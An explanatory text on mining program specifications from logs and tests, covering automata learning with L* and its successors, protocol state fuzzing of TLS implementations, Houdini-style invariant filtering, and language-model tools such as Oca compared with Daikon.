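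Synoptic combines short rules with a model of whole runs. As Nadimi and Zheng (2026), in *AutoFlows++*, explain, it mines ordering rules from the logs and then builds a finite-state model that is consistent with the logs. The rules constrain the model. To see why this is useful, suppose that a bank's system produces two logs:

- card, menu, cash
- app, menu, transfer

With k = 1, k-tails merges the state after `card` with the state after `app`, because `menu` follows both. The automaton then accepts "card, menu, transfer", which never happened. But the logs also support the rule "`card` is always eventually followed by `cash`", and a model that obeys this rule rejects that sequence.

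Such rules don't solve every problem with merging. In the password example, one rule might be that a wrong password always comes before a lock. The faulty automaton satisfies this rule because it accepts a lock only after at least one wrong password. Rules about which of two events comes first can't express a limit of three.

### Frequent sequences that are not requirements

Two events may often occur in the same order even if nothing requires it. If a program logs a heartbeat message every second, almost every event is eventually followed by a heartbeat. Programmers may also habitually make two calls in a certain order, such as the calls to set file attributes that Gabel and Su were able to make in either order. Conversely, a required order may rarely appear in the logs because it concerns a rare emergency.

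Events from separate activities can also seem related because they happen at the same time. Nadimi and Zheng study messages between the parts of a computer chip. When a processor requests data that isn't in the cache (a small, fast memory), the cache requests it from the main memory. If two processors request data at about the same time, their messages mix in the log, and a memory request may follow one processor's message even though the other processor caused it. Nadimi and Zheng warn that messages with a strong pattern in time may not depend on each other. Their tool first looks for patterns between individual pairs of components, where fewer messages can get mixed up, and combines these into longer sequences.

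A shuffle test checks whether a rule depends on the order of events. The researcher puts the events into random order and scores the rule again. If the score doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on the original order.

In *Explainable Rule Mining of IPv6 Extension-Header Presence Patterns from Paired-Vantage Captures*, Sinha, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) used this test on a rule about internet traffic. Packets can carry optional headers, such as a fragment header for data that has been split up. The mined rule linked small packets to the absence of a fragment header within the next four seconds. It scored between 87.4 and 98.9 percent at 21 receivers around the world, so it seemed to describe how the traffic changed over time.

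When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the packets at one receiver and mined the rule again, its score rose from 93 to 100 percent. The four-second window starts at zero, so a single packet can satisfy both parts of the rule. The dataset's creators had used large sizes for all their test packets with fragment headers, and the rule merely reflected this choice. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the packet sizes and the headers separately, breaking the link between them within each packet, the miner found no rule that met its threshold.

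The researchers also checked that shuffling can reveal a rule that does depend on order. They created an artificial log in which a marker always caused a certain event two packets later. Shuffling lowered the rule's score from 99.99 to 59.0 percent.

A rule that fails when the events are shuffled may still not be a requirement. In the real data, a packet with a fragment header usually came shortly after another such packet. The score for this pattern fell from 96.6 to 59.3 percent after shuffling, so the order mattered. But the pattern existed only because the experimenters had sent packets of the same type in bursts, which Sinha and colleagues could recognize because they knew the schedule.

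A shuffle test can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that a check of individual packets could replace a rule that needs a time window. In *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2026), shuffling changed one rule's score by only about 0.3 percentage points, because the first part of the rule was so common that nearly every window contained a match, whatever the order. Yet removing the time window and requiring both parts of the rule to hold for the same packet lowered the score by 78 points.

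The way researchers combine logs can also create false patterns. The clocks of the 21 receivers all started at zero and were not synchronized. When Kekatos and colleagues merged the logs without correcting for this, packets on different continents seemed to arrive within seconds of each other, which raised one rule's score from 11.6 to 91.6 percent. The increase disappeared when they separated the logs in time.

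### What Gold's results rule out

Even logs with no errors or omissions may not be enough to identify the rules. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that revises its answer after each sequence it sees. It sees only correct sequences, and every correct sequence eventually appears. The learner succeeds if it reaches the right answer at some point and never changes it again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language that a finite automaton can describe.

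The file example shows why. Suppose the program might allow at most two reads, at most three, at most some larger number, or any number. The learner first sees only logs with up to two reads. If two is the limit, it will never see a log with more, so it must eventually settle on "at most two". Then logs with three reads appear, and it must eventually settle on "at most three". If the program has no limit, the learner can keep changing its answer this way forever. A learner that jumps to "any number" will be wrong if the limit is the largest number it has seen so far.

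So no tool can guarantee that it will find the right automaton for every program from correct logs alone, however many there are. A tool may still be right most of the time. K-tails can find the right loop in the file example, but only because the user's choice of k favors a loop over a limit.

Ammons and colleagues get around Gold's result by assuming that correct sequences are common and incorrect ones are rare. The learner then only has to approximate how likely each sequence is, but no efficient method can do this for all automata. An efficient method exists for a class of automata without loops. Many specifications have loops, so the researchers chose a method that often works well but isn't guaranteed to.

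In 1978, Gold also showed that it is NP-hard to find the smallest automaton that correctly classifies a given set of correct and incorrect sequences. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The size matters because the tree of all correct logs also classifies the examples correctly, but it doesn't generalize.

A tool can still solve small problems exactly or find a reasonably small automaton for a large one, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest automaton quickly for every set of logs. Yang and colleagues say they limited Perracotta to a few events at a time because of this difficulty. Learning short formulas is not always easier. Kouteili and colleagues cite a proof that learning LTL formulas from examples is NP-hard even for some very restricted kinds of formula.

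### Learning from good and bad logs

The tool can avoid the mistake in the password example if it is also given one sequence that the program must reject, "wrong, wrong, wrong, right". If the tool merges any two of the states before the first, second and third attempts, the automaton will accept this sequence, so the tool has to keep all three states separate.

GR1MINE, a tool by Kouteili and colleagues, learns formulas from good and bad logs. The formulas are of a type called GR(1), and they describe how a system will behave if its surroundings behave in a certain way. For example, if clients keep releasing a shared connection, the controller will keep granting access to it. GR1MINE starts with the simplest formulas and uses a solver to check whether any is true of all the good logs and false of all the bad ones. If none is, it tries more complicated formulas.

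The researchers tested GR1MINE on 120 existing specifications. For each one, they generated 20 good and 20 bad logs and gave the tool three minutes to find a formula. They compared it with ATLAS, another tool that learns from good and bad logs:

| Tool | Formulas found | Formulas that a controller could satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| GR1MINE | 98 | 98 |
| ATLAS, any LTL formula | 51 | 39 |
| ATLAS, restricted to a simple GR(1) form | 23 | 23 |

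When ATLAS was allowed to use any LTL formula, it often found one that separated the logs but was useless as a specification. One required a controller to ensure that a request eventually arrived, although only the sender could make the request. Others were trivial, such as one stating that some signal eventually turns on. GR1MINE avoids formulas like the first because the user specifies which signals the controller can control.

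The researchers checked whether each formula separated the 40 logs and whether a controller could satisfy it, but they don't report whether it matched the specification that produced the logs. Each log had only six steps, so a formula could pass both checks and still be wrong about longer runs.

They also had the original specifications, which made it easy to generate bad logs. Outside an experiment, someone has to decide which logs are bad, and the most useful bad logs may not exist. The normal logs of the login program won't contain "wrong, wrong, wrong, right", because the account locks after the third wrong password. To learn that the program rejects this sequence, someone has to enter the right password after the lock and see what happens.

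## What does a learner gain by choosing the inputs?

An active learner chooses a sequence of inputs, such as a correct password after a lockout, runs the program on it and records the response. It therefore doesn't have to wait for a useful log.

Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm chooses its own inputs and, under certain assumptions, always finds exactly the right automaton. Gold had proved that no algorithm can do this from correct logs alone. Most active learners still follow L*'s design.

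### Membership and equivalence queries

L* gets its information from two kinds of query. The person or program that answers them is called the teacher.

- **A membership query** is a single sequence of inputs. The teacher answers whether the correct automaton accepts it.
- **An equivalence query** is a complete automaton that the learner proposes. The teacher answers yes if it is correct. Otherwise the teacher returns a counterexample, a sequence that one of the two automata accepts and the other rejects.

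With a real program, a membership query is an ordinary test. The tool resets the program, enters the inputs and observes the result. But tests alone can't identify the correct automaton, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of results, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw. Equivalence queries alone would be enough in principle, since a learner could propose every possible automaton in turn, but this would take far too long.

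### A worked run of L*

Suppose a fan has two buttons. Button `a` switches it from off to slow, from slow to fast, and from fast back to off. Button `b` only makes it beep. The fan is off whenever the number of `a` presses so far is divisible by three. The learner knows there are two buttons but can observe only whether the fan is on or off, not its speed.

L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Some of its rows are sequences that represent the states found so far, and the others are those same sequences with one more press added. L* starts with one state, the fan before any press, and tries each button. After `b` the fan is still off, but after `a` it is on, and no state in the table has that result. The table is not closed, which means that some press leads to a state that the model lacks. L* makes `a` a state and tries both buttons from there:

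| Presses | Role in the table | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| None | State | Off |
| `a` | State | On |
| `b` | One more press | Off |
| `aa` | One more press | On |
| `ab` | One more press | On |

The table is now closed, because every result in the last three rows matches a state. L* builds a model with two states, in which the fan is off until someone presses `a` and then stays on forever. It proposes this model in an equivalence query, and the teacher returns the counterexample `aaa`, which leaves the real fan off.

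L* adds `aaa` and its beginnings, `a` and `aa`, to the states and tries each button after them. The fan is on after `a` and also on after `aa`, so these two look like the same state. If they were, another press of `a` would have the same effect on both. But the fan is on after `aa` and off after `aaa`. The table is inconsistent, and L* repairs it by adding a column for what happens after one more `a`:

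| Presses | Fan now | Fan after one more `a` |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | On |
| `a` | On | On |
| `aa` | On | Off |
| `aaa` | Off | On |
| `b` | Off | On |
| `ab` | On | On |
| `aab` | On | Off |
| `aaaa` | On | On |
| `aaab` | Off | On |

The new column separates `a` from `aa`. The rows contain only three different patterns, so the model has three states. The row for `aaa` matches the row for no presses, so the third press returns the fan to its starting state. Each row that ends in `b` matches the same row without the `b`, which means `b` changes nothing. This model is exact, and the teacher accepts it. The run took 14 different sequences and two equivalence queries. L* distinguished the slow state from the fast one without observing the speed.

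### The number of queries

Björklund, Björklund and Martens, in *Learning Algorithms*, give Angluin's bound on the running time. If the program has k possible inputs, the smallest correct automaton has n states and the longest counterexample has m inputs, the time grows no faster than

km²n² + kmn³

If the teacher always returns the shortest counterexample, the bound becomes kn⁴. Because the bound is polynomial, doubling the number of states, n, multiplies the worst-case time by a fixed factor (16 for kn⁴), whereas an exponential method would soon take too long to be practical.

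Much of the reason is that L* never needs more than n equivalence queries. Each counterexample reveals at least one state missing from the model, and the model can't have more states than the smallest correct automaton. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* proves that a more economical version of L* fills its table with at most n²(1 + k) membership queries, which is 27 for the fan.

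The Oxford version also handles long counterexamples better. The original algorithm adds every beginning of a counterexample to the table, so a counterexample of 1,000 presses adds 1,000 rows. The Oxford version instead searches for a single press at which the model goes wrong. It replaces the first half of the counterexample with the short sequence that leads to the same state in the model. If the program's final answer stays the same, the model makes a mistake in the second half, and if the answer changes, it makes one in the first. Halving the range repeatedly finds such a press in about ten queries.

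These bounds assume that the program behaves like a finite automaton, always responds the same way to the same sequence, and can be reset. They also depend heavily on a teacher that supplies counterexamples. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considers an automaton that accepts only one secret string of n binary digits. If the teacher answers equivalence queries with only yes or no, any algorithm may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For a string of 20 digits, that is 1,048,575 queries to learn an automaton with 22 states. With counterexamples, the learner can propose an automaton that rejects everything, and the only counterexample the teacher can give is the secret string.

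### Substitutes for the equivalence query

A real program can't answer an equivalence query. Björklund and colleagues note that a teacher who could answer both kinds of query would seem to need the correct automaton already, and could just hand it over. In practice, a tool runs a set of tests and compares each result with the model's prediction. A mismatch serves as the counterexample. If every result matches, the tool accepts the model, so whether it catches an error depends on which tests it runs.

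One option is to draw the tests at random. Angluin shows how many are enough. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the tool draws

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

sequences, rounded up. Here ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse model. For an error rate of 1 percent and a risk of 5 percent, the tool needs 369 sequences for the first equivalence query and 439 for the second. The formula works because a model that is wrong on at least a share ε of the sequences passes N random tests with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N. With N from the formula, this is no more than δ/2 for the first query, δ/4 for the second and so on, and these risks add up to at most δ.

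The resulting model is "probably approximately correct", but only for sequences from the same source as the tests. Suppose the tests for the fan come from people who never press more than two buttons. The wrong two-state model makes no mistakes on such sequences, so it passes no matter how many the tool draws. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't cover sequences with a third press. Random sampling is therefore a poor fit for security, because an attacker can choose a sequence that ordinary users would never enter.

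Conformance testing chooses the tests systematically. The W-method, which de Ruiter and Poll credit to Chow, builds each test from three parts:

1. Inputs that lead to one of the model's states and then take one of its transitions.
2. Any sequence of up to d further inputs, where d is the number of additional states that the program might have.
3. Inputs that tell the model's states apart, to check where the program has ended up.

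If the program has at most d more states than the model, and all the tests agree with the model, then the model is exact. For the two-state model of the fan, d = 0 gives the five sequences in the earlier table, and all of them agree with the wrong model. With d = 1 there are 11 sequences, including `aaa`, which exposes the mistake.

But nobody knows the right d, and each increase requires many more tests. A program with k inputs has k^d sequences of length d to try in the middle of a test. With eight inputs, that is 64 sequences for d = 2 and more than a billion for d = 10. A login program that locks an account after 100 wrong passwords would look like one that never locks accounts.

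### Flaws in TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The client and server first exchange "handshake" messages to agree on keys. Each side then sends a `ChangeCipherSpec` message to announce that it will encrypt everything it sends afterward. Next it sends `Finished`, which contains a code computed from the whole handshake so that the other side can detect tampering. The client and server should exchange application data, such as a web page, only after both have sent these messages.

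In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), de Ruiter and Poll learned models of nine implementations. They used LearnLib, a library with a modified version of L*, and the W-method with d = 2. Each transition in these models includes the server's response, so the table contains responses instead of "accept" and "reject". The server models had between 6 and 16 states, and learning one took between 6 minutes and a little over 8 hours.

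The researchers then inspected the models by hand for unnecessary states and for unexpected paths to application data. They found new security flaws in three implementations:

| Implementation | States | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | A "heartbeat" message, which normally keeps a connection open, erases the server's record of the handshake so far, so the check for tampering no longer covers it |
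| Java Secure Socket Extension 1.8.0_25 | 9 | If the client leaves out `ChangeCipherSpec`, the server accepts unencrypted data |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 11 | A second `ChangeCipherSpec` after the handshake makes both directions use the same keys |

Ordinary logs would be unlikely to reveal any of these, because a well-behaved client doesn't omit `ChangeCipherSpec` or send it twice. An active learner routinely tries such sequences.

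The flaws also differ in how easy they are to exploit. To exploit the GnuTLS flaw, an attacker has to get both sides to erase their records at the same time, which de Ruiter and Poll think might be hard. The Java flaw is more serious, since both applications would treat the connection as secure while anyone on the line could read and change what the client sent. Beurdouche and colleagues found the Java flaw independently.

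The developers fixed all three, and the researchers learned new models of GnuTLS and the Java library to confirm the fixes. The GnuTLS model shrank from 12 states to 7. The Java model still had 9, so counting states is not enough to detect a flaw.

People still had to judge what counted as a flaw, because the TLS standard has no official state machine and every implementation produced a different model. In *Protocol state machines and session languages*, Poll, de Ruiter and Schubert name sloppy specification of the inputs a program should accept as a root cause of many security vulnerabilities. But intent is less of a problem here than it was for the overdraft in `withdraw`, because any unnecessary behavior in a security protocol is suspicious. De Ruiter and Poll's example of a correct model was the six-state one for RSA BSAFE for Java, which has a single path to application data.

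Someone can also use the differences to identify the software on a remote server from its responses. Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, learned models of more than 200 versions of two major TLS implementations for this purpose.

### Bank cards, networks and old software

Fides Aarts, de Ruiter and Poll had earlier learned models of the payment software on bank cards from several countries. Learning each model took between 855 and 1,696 queries, and the models had four to eight states. The researchers found no security problems, but even cards that followed the same MasterCard standard behaved differently.

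A handheld reader for online banking was harder to test because someone has to press its keys, so Georg Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot to do it. They learned a four-state model of an older reader and used it to confirm a known attack. From a three-state model of the reader's successor, they found that the manufacturer had fixed the problem.

Paul Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues learned models of the Linux, Windows and FreeBSD implementations of TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data reliably. They then used a model checker, a tool that examines every path through a finite model, to explore how a client and a server could interact. They found several departures from the standard, including that the Windows 8 client could abort a connection where the standard calls for an orderly close.

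At Philips, engineers were replacing an old program that starts up and shuts down medical imaging equipment, and the new program had to behave exactly like the old one. Mathijs Schuts and colleagues learned a model of each program and compared the models automatically. Every difference was either a mistake in one of the models, which they corrected with more learning, or a real difference between the programs. They found problems in both programs. Comparing learned models avoids the need for a specification, although a person still has to decide which program is right when they differ.

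### The mapper

A TLS server receives `Finished` as encrypted bytes that depend on all the earlier messages. LearnLib works only with a short list of names such as `Finished`, so someone has to write a mapper, a program that turns each name into a real message and each response back into a name. The mapper that de Ruiter and Poll wrote has to store keys, compute codes and determine when to encrypt. It is in effect a TLS implementation that can send any message at any time. They describe writing it as the main effort in their method, but one mapper works for every implementation of a protocol.

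The choice of input messages limits what the learner can find. The main list for servers had eight messages, all correctly formed, so the method would have missed Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL bug that attackers triggered with a heartbeat message that misstated its own length. Beurdouche and colleagues supported deliberately weakened encryption options but not heartbeat messages, while de Ruiter and Poll supported heartbeat messages but not the weakened options. This partly explains why the two teams found different flaws.

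The model describes the mapper as well as the program. In the model of OpenSSL 1.0.1j, a client that opens with two greetings instead of one can never complete the handshake. OpenSSL restarted its record of the handshake at the second greeting but the mapper did not, so their codes no longer matched. Someone who thought the model described only OpenSSL would draw the wrong conclusion.

Other problems arise when the program doesn't behave like a finite automaton:

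- OpenSSL saved up heartbeat messages during the handshake and answered them afterward. The number of waiting messages had no limit, so no finite model could describe it. The researchers had to remove heartbeat messages from the list, and their OpenSSL models therefore say nothing about them.
- One implementation, miTLS, sometimes answered so late that the mapper took the answer for a response to the next message. The server seemed to behave unpredictably until the researchers made the mapper wait longer.
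- The TCP models leave out timing and the resending of lost data.

Numbers are a more general difficulty. Suppose a bank account holds 100 and refuses overdrafts, and a mapper turns the name `withdraw` into a withdrawal of 60. L* will learn that the account allows one withdrawal and refuses the next. With withdrawals of 30, it will learn that the account allows three. If the mapper picks a random amount each time, the same sequence of names will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, which L* can't handle. None of these models contains the rule that the amount must not exceed the balance, which Daikon finds easily from recorded values.

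Some newer tools learn register automata, which can store values and test them for equality. One of them, Tomte, builds part of the mapper automatically. It starts by ignoring all the data, and when the same sequence produces different responses, it adds a distinction to explain them. Equality tests are enough for a rule such as "a session number must match the one the server issued", but not for a rule that compares an amount with a balance.

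### Faster learners

L* fills every cell of its table, although many of the answers don't help to tell states apart. Later algorithms replace the table with a decision tree that holds only the inputs needed to do so. TTT, by Malte Isberner and colleagues, also shortens inputs that a long counterexample has made unnecessarily long. Joshua Moerman and A. Fedotov compared several combinations of learning and testing methods on a large set of protocols, control programs and circuits. On average, L* needed 3.9 times as many inputs as TTT, counting the inputs used for testing.

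*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presents L#, an algorithm that looks for differences between states instead of similarities. Two states are "apart" if some sequence of inputs has produced different outputs from them. L# stores its observations in a tree, much as k-tails does with logs. But k-tails merges two states if the logs happen to show no relevant difference between them, while L# chooses inputs to rule out all but one known state before it treats a new state as that one. In the worst case, the number of queries L# needs grows at the same rate as for the best earlier algorithms, and a prototype was competitive with them in experiments.

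Better learning algorithms can remove only part of the work. For every TLS server in the 2015 study, the tests that replaced equivalence queries outnumbered the membership queries. Learning the 12-state GnuTLS model took 1,370 membership queries and 5,613 tests. Much of the potential reduction therefore lies in skipping tests with predictable results.

De Ruiter and Poll reduced the number of tests by using the fact that a server which has closed the connection will not respond to anything else. Once a test closed the connection, they didn't try longer tests that began with the same messages. For a newer version of GnuTLS and a larger set of messages, this cut the number of tests from 68,578 to 4,126 and the time from over 4 hours to 27 minutes. It helped little with RSA BSAFE for C, which leaves the connection open at the end of the protocol, needed 26,353 tests and took the longest of all.

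More recent work gives the learner other kinds of advance knowledge. *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (2024) extends L# to use existing models as a starting point. This suits software that changes gradually, such as OpenSSL, whose models shrank from 16 states to 11, 10 and 7 over four versions. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) uses a reference that describes which sequences avoid errors. If an input has worked in one state and the reference rules it out in another, the learner can treat the two states as different without another test. However, a wrong entry in the reference could make the learner separate states that are the same.

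Most studies of TLS have used copies of open-source software that the researchers ran themselves. *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to servers on the internet. Each query then takes longer, and a learner makes thousands of them. A delayed reply can also look like a change in the server's behavior, as it did with miTLS.

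## Can proof tools and language models improve the guesses?

More tests remove only some of the accidental properties from Daikon's output. A verifier can remove others because it covers every possible run, but it needs properties to prove, which a miner can supply. Many tools therefore combine the two in a guess-and-check loop. Traces, templates or a language model supply the candidates, and a verifier accepts or refutes each one. The tool then deletes or repairs those that fail and repeats the check.

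*Verification for legacy programs* describes an early example, in which Ernst and his colleagues used Daikon's results as intermediate facts in proofs about three distributed algorithms. Machine-checked proofs need many such facts, which a person usually has to supply. The facts and proof steps that the tools suggested removed about 90 percent of this work.

### Properties that a verifier can prove

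A property can always hold and still be impossible to prove by itself. Donaldson's *Invariant Generation Using Houdini* gives the example of a loop in which x starts at 1 and each pass replaces x with 1 − x. The value alternates between 1 and 0, so x ≥ 0 always holds. But the verifier assumes only that x ≥ 0 before a pass and checks whether x ≥ 0 afterward. The check fails because the assumption allows x to be 100,000, which would make the next value −99,999.

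An inductive invariant is a property that is true at the start and preserved by every step. Suppose each step replaces x with 1 − x. Neither x ≥ 0 nor x ≤ 1 is inductive alone, but the two together are, because 1 − x lies between 0 and 1 whenever x does. A tool that tested candidates one at a time would discard both.

### The Houdini algorithm

Houdini avoids this problem by testing all the candidates together. Flanagan and Leino (2000), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, designed it to work with ESC/Java, a verifier that warns of possible errors in Java programs. The algorithm has four steps:

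1. Add all the candidates to the program.
2. Have the verifier check each candidate, using all the remaining candidates as assumptions.
3. Delete the candidates that the verifier refutes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the verifier refutes nothing.

Here is a loop that counts from 0 to n, where n is never negative:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
```

Suppose that every test used a value of n between 7 and 13, as in the array-sum program. A miner might then propose these four candidates for the head of the loop:

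| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i ≥ 0 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| i ≤ n | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| n ≤ 13 | Fails | – | – |
| i ≤ 13 | Holds | Fails | – |

In round 1, the verifier refutes n ≤ 13 because a caller could supply 20. It accepts i ≤ 13 only because it still assumes n ≤ 13 and the loop never takes i past n. In round 2, without that assumption, i could be 13 while n is 20. The next iteration would then raise i to 14, so Houdini deletes i ≤ 13 too. In round 3, the verifier proves the remaining pair. The loop stops only when i is at least n, which together with i ≤ n proves that i equals n at the end.

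Houdini always stops, because every round except the last deletes at least one candidate. It also finds the largest set of candidates that the verifier can prove together. The members of that set are enough to prove one another, and extra assumptions can't invalidate a proof, so Houdini never deletes any of them.

Flanagan and Leino generated their candidates from the program's text, without running it. For each whole-number field, for instance, Houdini guesses all six comparisons (such as < and ≥) with −1, 0, 1 and certain other fields. Contradictory guesses do no harm here, because the verifier refutes at least one of them. The surviving candidates told ESC/Java enough about each program to eliminate many of its warnings, most of which were false alarms:

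| Program | Lines of code | Warnings before Houdini | Warnings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java2Html | 500 | 56 | 11 |
| WebSampler | 2,000 | 252 | 41 |
| PachyClient | 11,000 | 1,250 | 545 |

Ernst describes an experiment in which 41 programmers tried to verify a small program with ESC/Java. Some had help from Houdini, some had Daikon's results from good or poor tests, and some had no help. Both tools improved the programmers' chances of success, and even Daikon's very inaccurate results from tiny test suites helped. The programmers complained that Houdini was slow and opaque, and that Daikon reported too much when the tests were poor.

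### Learning from implications

Houdini can delete candidates but can't combine them in new ways. Suppose n may now be negative. If n is −5, the loop never runs and i stays at 0, so i ≤ n is false from the start and Houdini deletes it. The property "n < 0 or i ≤ n" always holds, but Houdini can find it only if the whole expression is on the list of candidates.

Learning from implication counterexamples (ICE), which Pranav Garg and colleagues introduced in 2014, lets a learner build such properties itself. Suppose the user wants to prove that i equals n at the end whenever n is not negative. When a proposed property fails, the verifier returns one of these:

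- **A state that the property must allow.** The program really does start with i = 0 and n = −5, for example.
- **A state that the property must rule out.** With i = 5 and n = 3, the loop would stop although i doesn't equal n.
- **An implication.** This is a pair of states, where one pass of the loop leads from one to the other. If the property allows the state before the pass, it must also allow the state after it.

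Implications are needed because a failed check often doesn't show whether a property is too strict or too loose. When the verifier refutes i ≤ 13, it finds that a pass can take i from 13 to 14 when n is 20, but not whether the program ever reaches i = 13 with that n. The property may therefore be too strict because it rules out 14, or too loose because it allows 13. A learner that needs a definite label for every state would force the verifier to label these two without enough evidence. An ICE learner accepts the pair without labels and either allows 14 or rules out 13, whichever fits the other evidence.

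A later version of ICE learns decision trees. For this loop, it could learn the property that Houdini could not assemble, using a tree that tests whether n is negative and, if it isn't, whether i ≤ n.

### Filtering with blockchain records

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, often to manage money. The blockchain permanently records every transaction, so a specification miner can use the contract's entire history as a trace. *Automated Invariant Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2024) presents InvCon+, which fills templates from this history and then filters the candidate invariants with a loop like Houdini's.

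One of their examples is a function that moves tokens between accounts but does nothing if the recipient's address is 0. The history might suggest these candidates:

- **The recipient's address is not 0.** This held in every transaction, but the verifier refutes it because anyone can call the function with 0.
- **The payer's balance falls by the amount.** This failed in some transactions, because people can send tokens to themselves.

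Daikon would report the one that always held and drop the other. InvCon+ keeps both and combines them into the claim that if the recipient's address is not 0, the payer's balance falls by the amount. The verifier refutes this too, because people can make payments to themselves. InvCon+ then adds the condition that the payer and the recipient are different, and the verifier proves the result. InvCon+ creates these combinations only as it needs them, because there are far too many to list in advance. It also analyzes the code to skip combinations of variables that can't affect each other.

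Liu, Zhang and Li tested InvCon+ on 371 real contracts and report no false positives. This is expected, because InvCon+ outputs only properties that its verifier has proved. Any false positives would have to come from errors in the verifier or in the translation of the contract into the verifier's language.

### What a proof doesn't settle

A verifier can easily prove that `withdraw` returns balance − amount. It can also prove that the result is negative whenever the amount exceeds the balance, a property that a miner might propose if one test overdrew the account. The proof is correct, so the loop keeps the property even though it describes a bug. The verifier also refutes the rule that the bank wanted, "the result is never negative", and Houdini deletes it.

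Refuted candidates can therefore help users find bugs. Flanagan and Leino were surprised to find that displaying them, with the reason for each refutation, was the most important part of Houdini's user interface. Suppose a method assumes its argument is never null, but Houdini has refuted that candidate. The user can click on the candidate to see which call might pass null, and that call may be the real bug.

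Some proofs also guarantee less than they appear to. ESC/Java misses certain errors by design. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Basic Specifications?* that one bad axiom, a statement the verifier accepts without checking, can invalidate an entire verification. Guesses about library code that the verifier can't see pose a similar risk. If Houdini guessed both that a library method's result is negative and that it isn't, nothing would refute either guess. ESC/Java would then treat the method as never returning and would not check the code after the call. Flanagan and Leino therefore had Houdini make only compatible guesses about libraries.

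### Candidates from language models

A language model can propose candidates that no one has written a template for. *Path2Spec* (2026) describes two tools that combine a model with a verifier. AutoSpec deletes the candidates that fail, while SpecGen returns the verifier's error messages to the model so that it can repair the failed candidates. Chen and colleagues compared the two strategies and found that deletion was more efficient, but repair corrected more mistakes and preserved more expressive specifications.

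*Path2Spec* objects that both tools aim only for specifications that pass the verifier, even though weak ones can pass too. Both tools also work from the code without observing any runs.

### How Oca works

Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg replace the verifier with test runs in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (preprint, October 2026). Their tool, Oca, asks a language model for up to five conditions at the entry and exit of each Java method. Oca gives the model the method's code, the variables in scope and a description of the surrounding class. It then compiles the conditions into the program and runs the project's own tests. Oca reports a condition if the tests evaluate it at least once and it is never false.

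One example is a method in Spring, a popular Java framework, that converts a collection into another type of object. If the collection already has a suitable type, the method returns it unchanged. Oca expresses this as

`!sourceType.isAssignableTo(targetType) || result == source`

This condition means that either the source doesn't fit the target type or the result is the source itself. The condition calls `isAssignableTo`, a Spring method, so it could not come from a general list of templates. For the method it describes, Daikon reports only that one of the object's fields does not change.

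Unlike Daikon, Oca runs its checks inside the program, where they can disturb the run, so it needs several safeguards. Before the tests start, it rejects conditions that are always true by their form, that create objects or that don't compile. The others can still cause three kinds of trouble during the run:

- **Side effects.** A condition that asks a list for its next item may move the program's place in the list, so that the program then skips an item. Tools that try to prove code free of side effects reject too many harmless conditions, so Oca relies on the tests instead. If a test fails only when the conditions are present, Oca reruns it with smaller and smaller groups of them until it isolates the culprits. It disables these and runs the tests again to confirm. A side effect that no test notices goes undetected.
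- **Nested evaluation.** A condition may call a method that contains conditions of its own. Oca would then be judging those on inputs that the program never supplied, and two methods could keep triggering each other's conditions forever. While one condition is running, Oca therefore skips any others on the same thread (a sequence of steps that the program carries out independently).
- **Hangs.** A condition may also get stuck without triggering any others. If the program produces no output for too long or exceeds its time limit, Oca stops it and disables the condition that was running. It then starts again with twice as much time, up to a fixed maximum.

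Oca's language model proposes conditions based on names, documentation and code, and the test runs only eliminate them. The researchers also tried showing the model inputs and outputs from real runs. When the model was given only the method's code and the variables in scope, 19,273 conditions survived the tests on six projects. Adding the recorded values reduced this to 18,804, while adding the description of the class raised it to 20,518. These counts are a poor measure of quality because a trivial condition counts as much as a useful one. In a small sample of methods, the recorded values sometimes led the model to propose conditions that merely reflected those particular runs, such as a range of numbers. The final version of Oca leaves out the recorded values.

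### Oca compared with Daikon

Arvan and colleagues ran Oca and Daikon on 11 Java projects. On average, 28 percent of the invariants that Oca reported called a project-specific method, and 5 percent related more than three variables. Daikon's templates allow neither, so it scores zero on both measures. The researchers chose these measures because they are objective, but the measures don't count the useful properties that Daikon found and Oca missed. In a blinded inspection, Oca's output had fewer false positives than Daikon's.

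To measure usefulness, the researchers took 25 real bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of Java bugs and their fixes. They ran each tool on the faulty program, leaving out the tests that reveal the bug, and kept the invariants that held. A tool exposed the bug if one of its invariants failed on the tests they had left out but held throughout the tests of the corrected program. Each project contributed five bugs:

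| Project | Exposed by Oca | Exposed by Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| Cli | 0 | 0 |
| Codec | 2 | 1 |
| Collections | 5 | 1 |
| Gson | 1 | 0 |
| Math | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **9** | **4** |

Most of Oca's lead comes from Collections. On the other four projects, Oca exposed four bugs and Daikon exposed three. The sample is small, and the model may have seen some of the bugs and their fixes in training, because Defects4J has been public since 2014. But the researchers left out 11 projects that Daikon's recorder could not process, which may favor Daikon.

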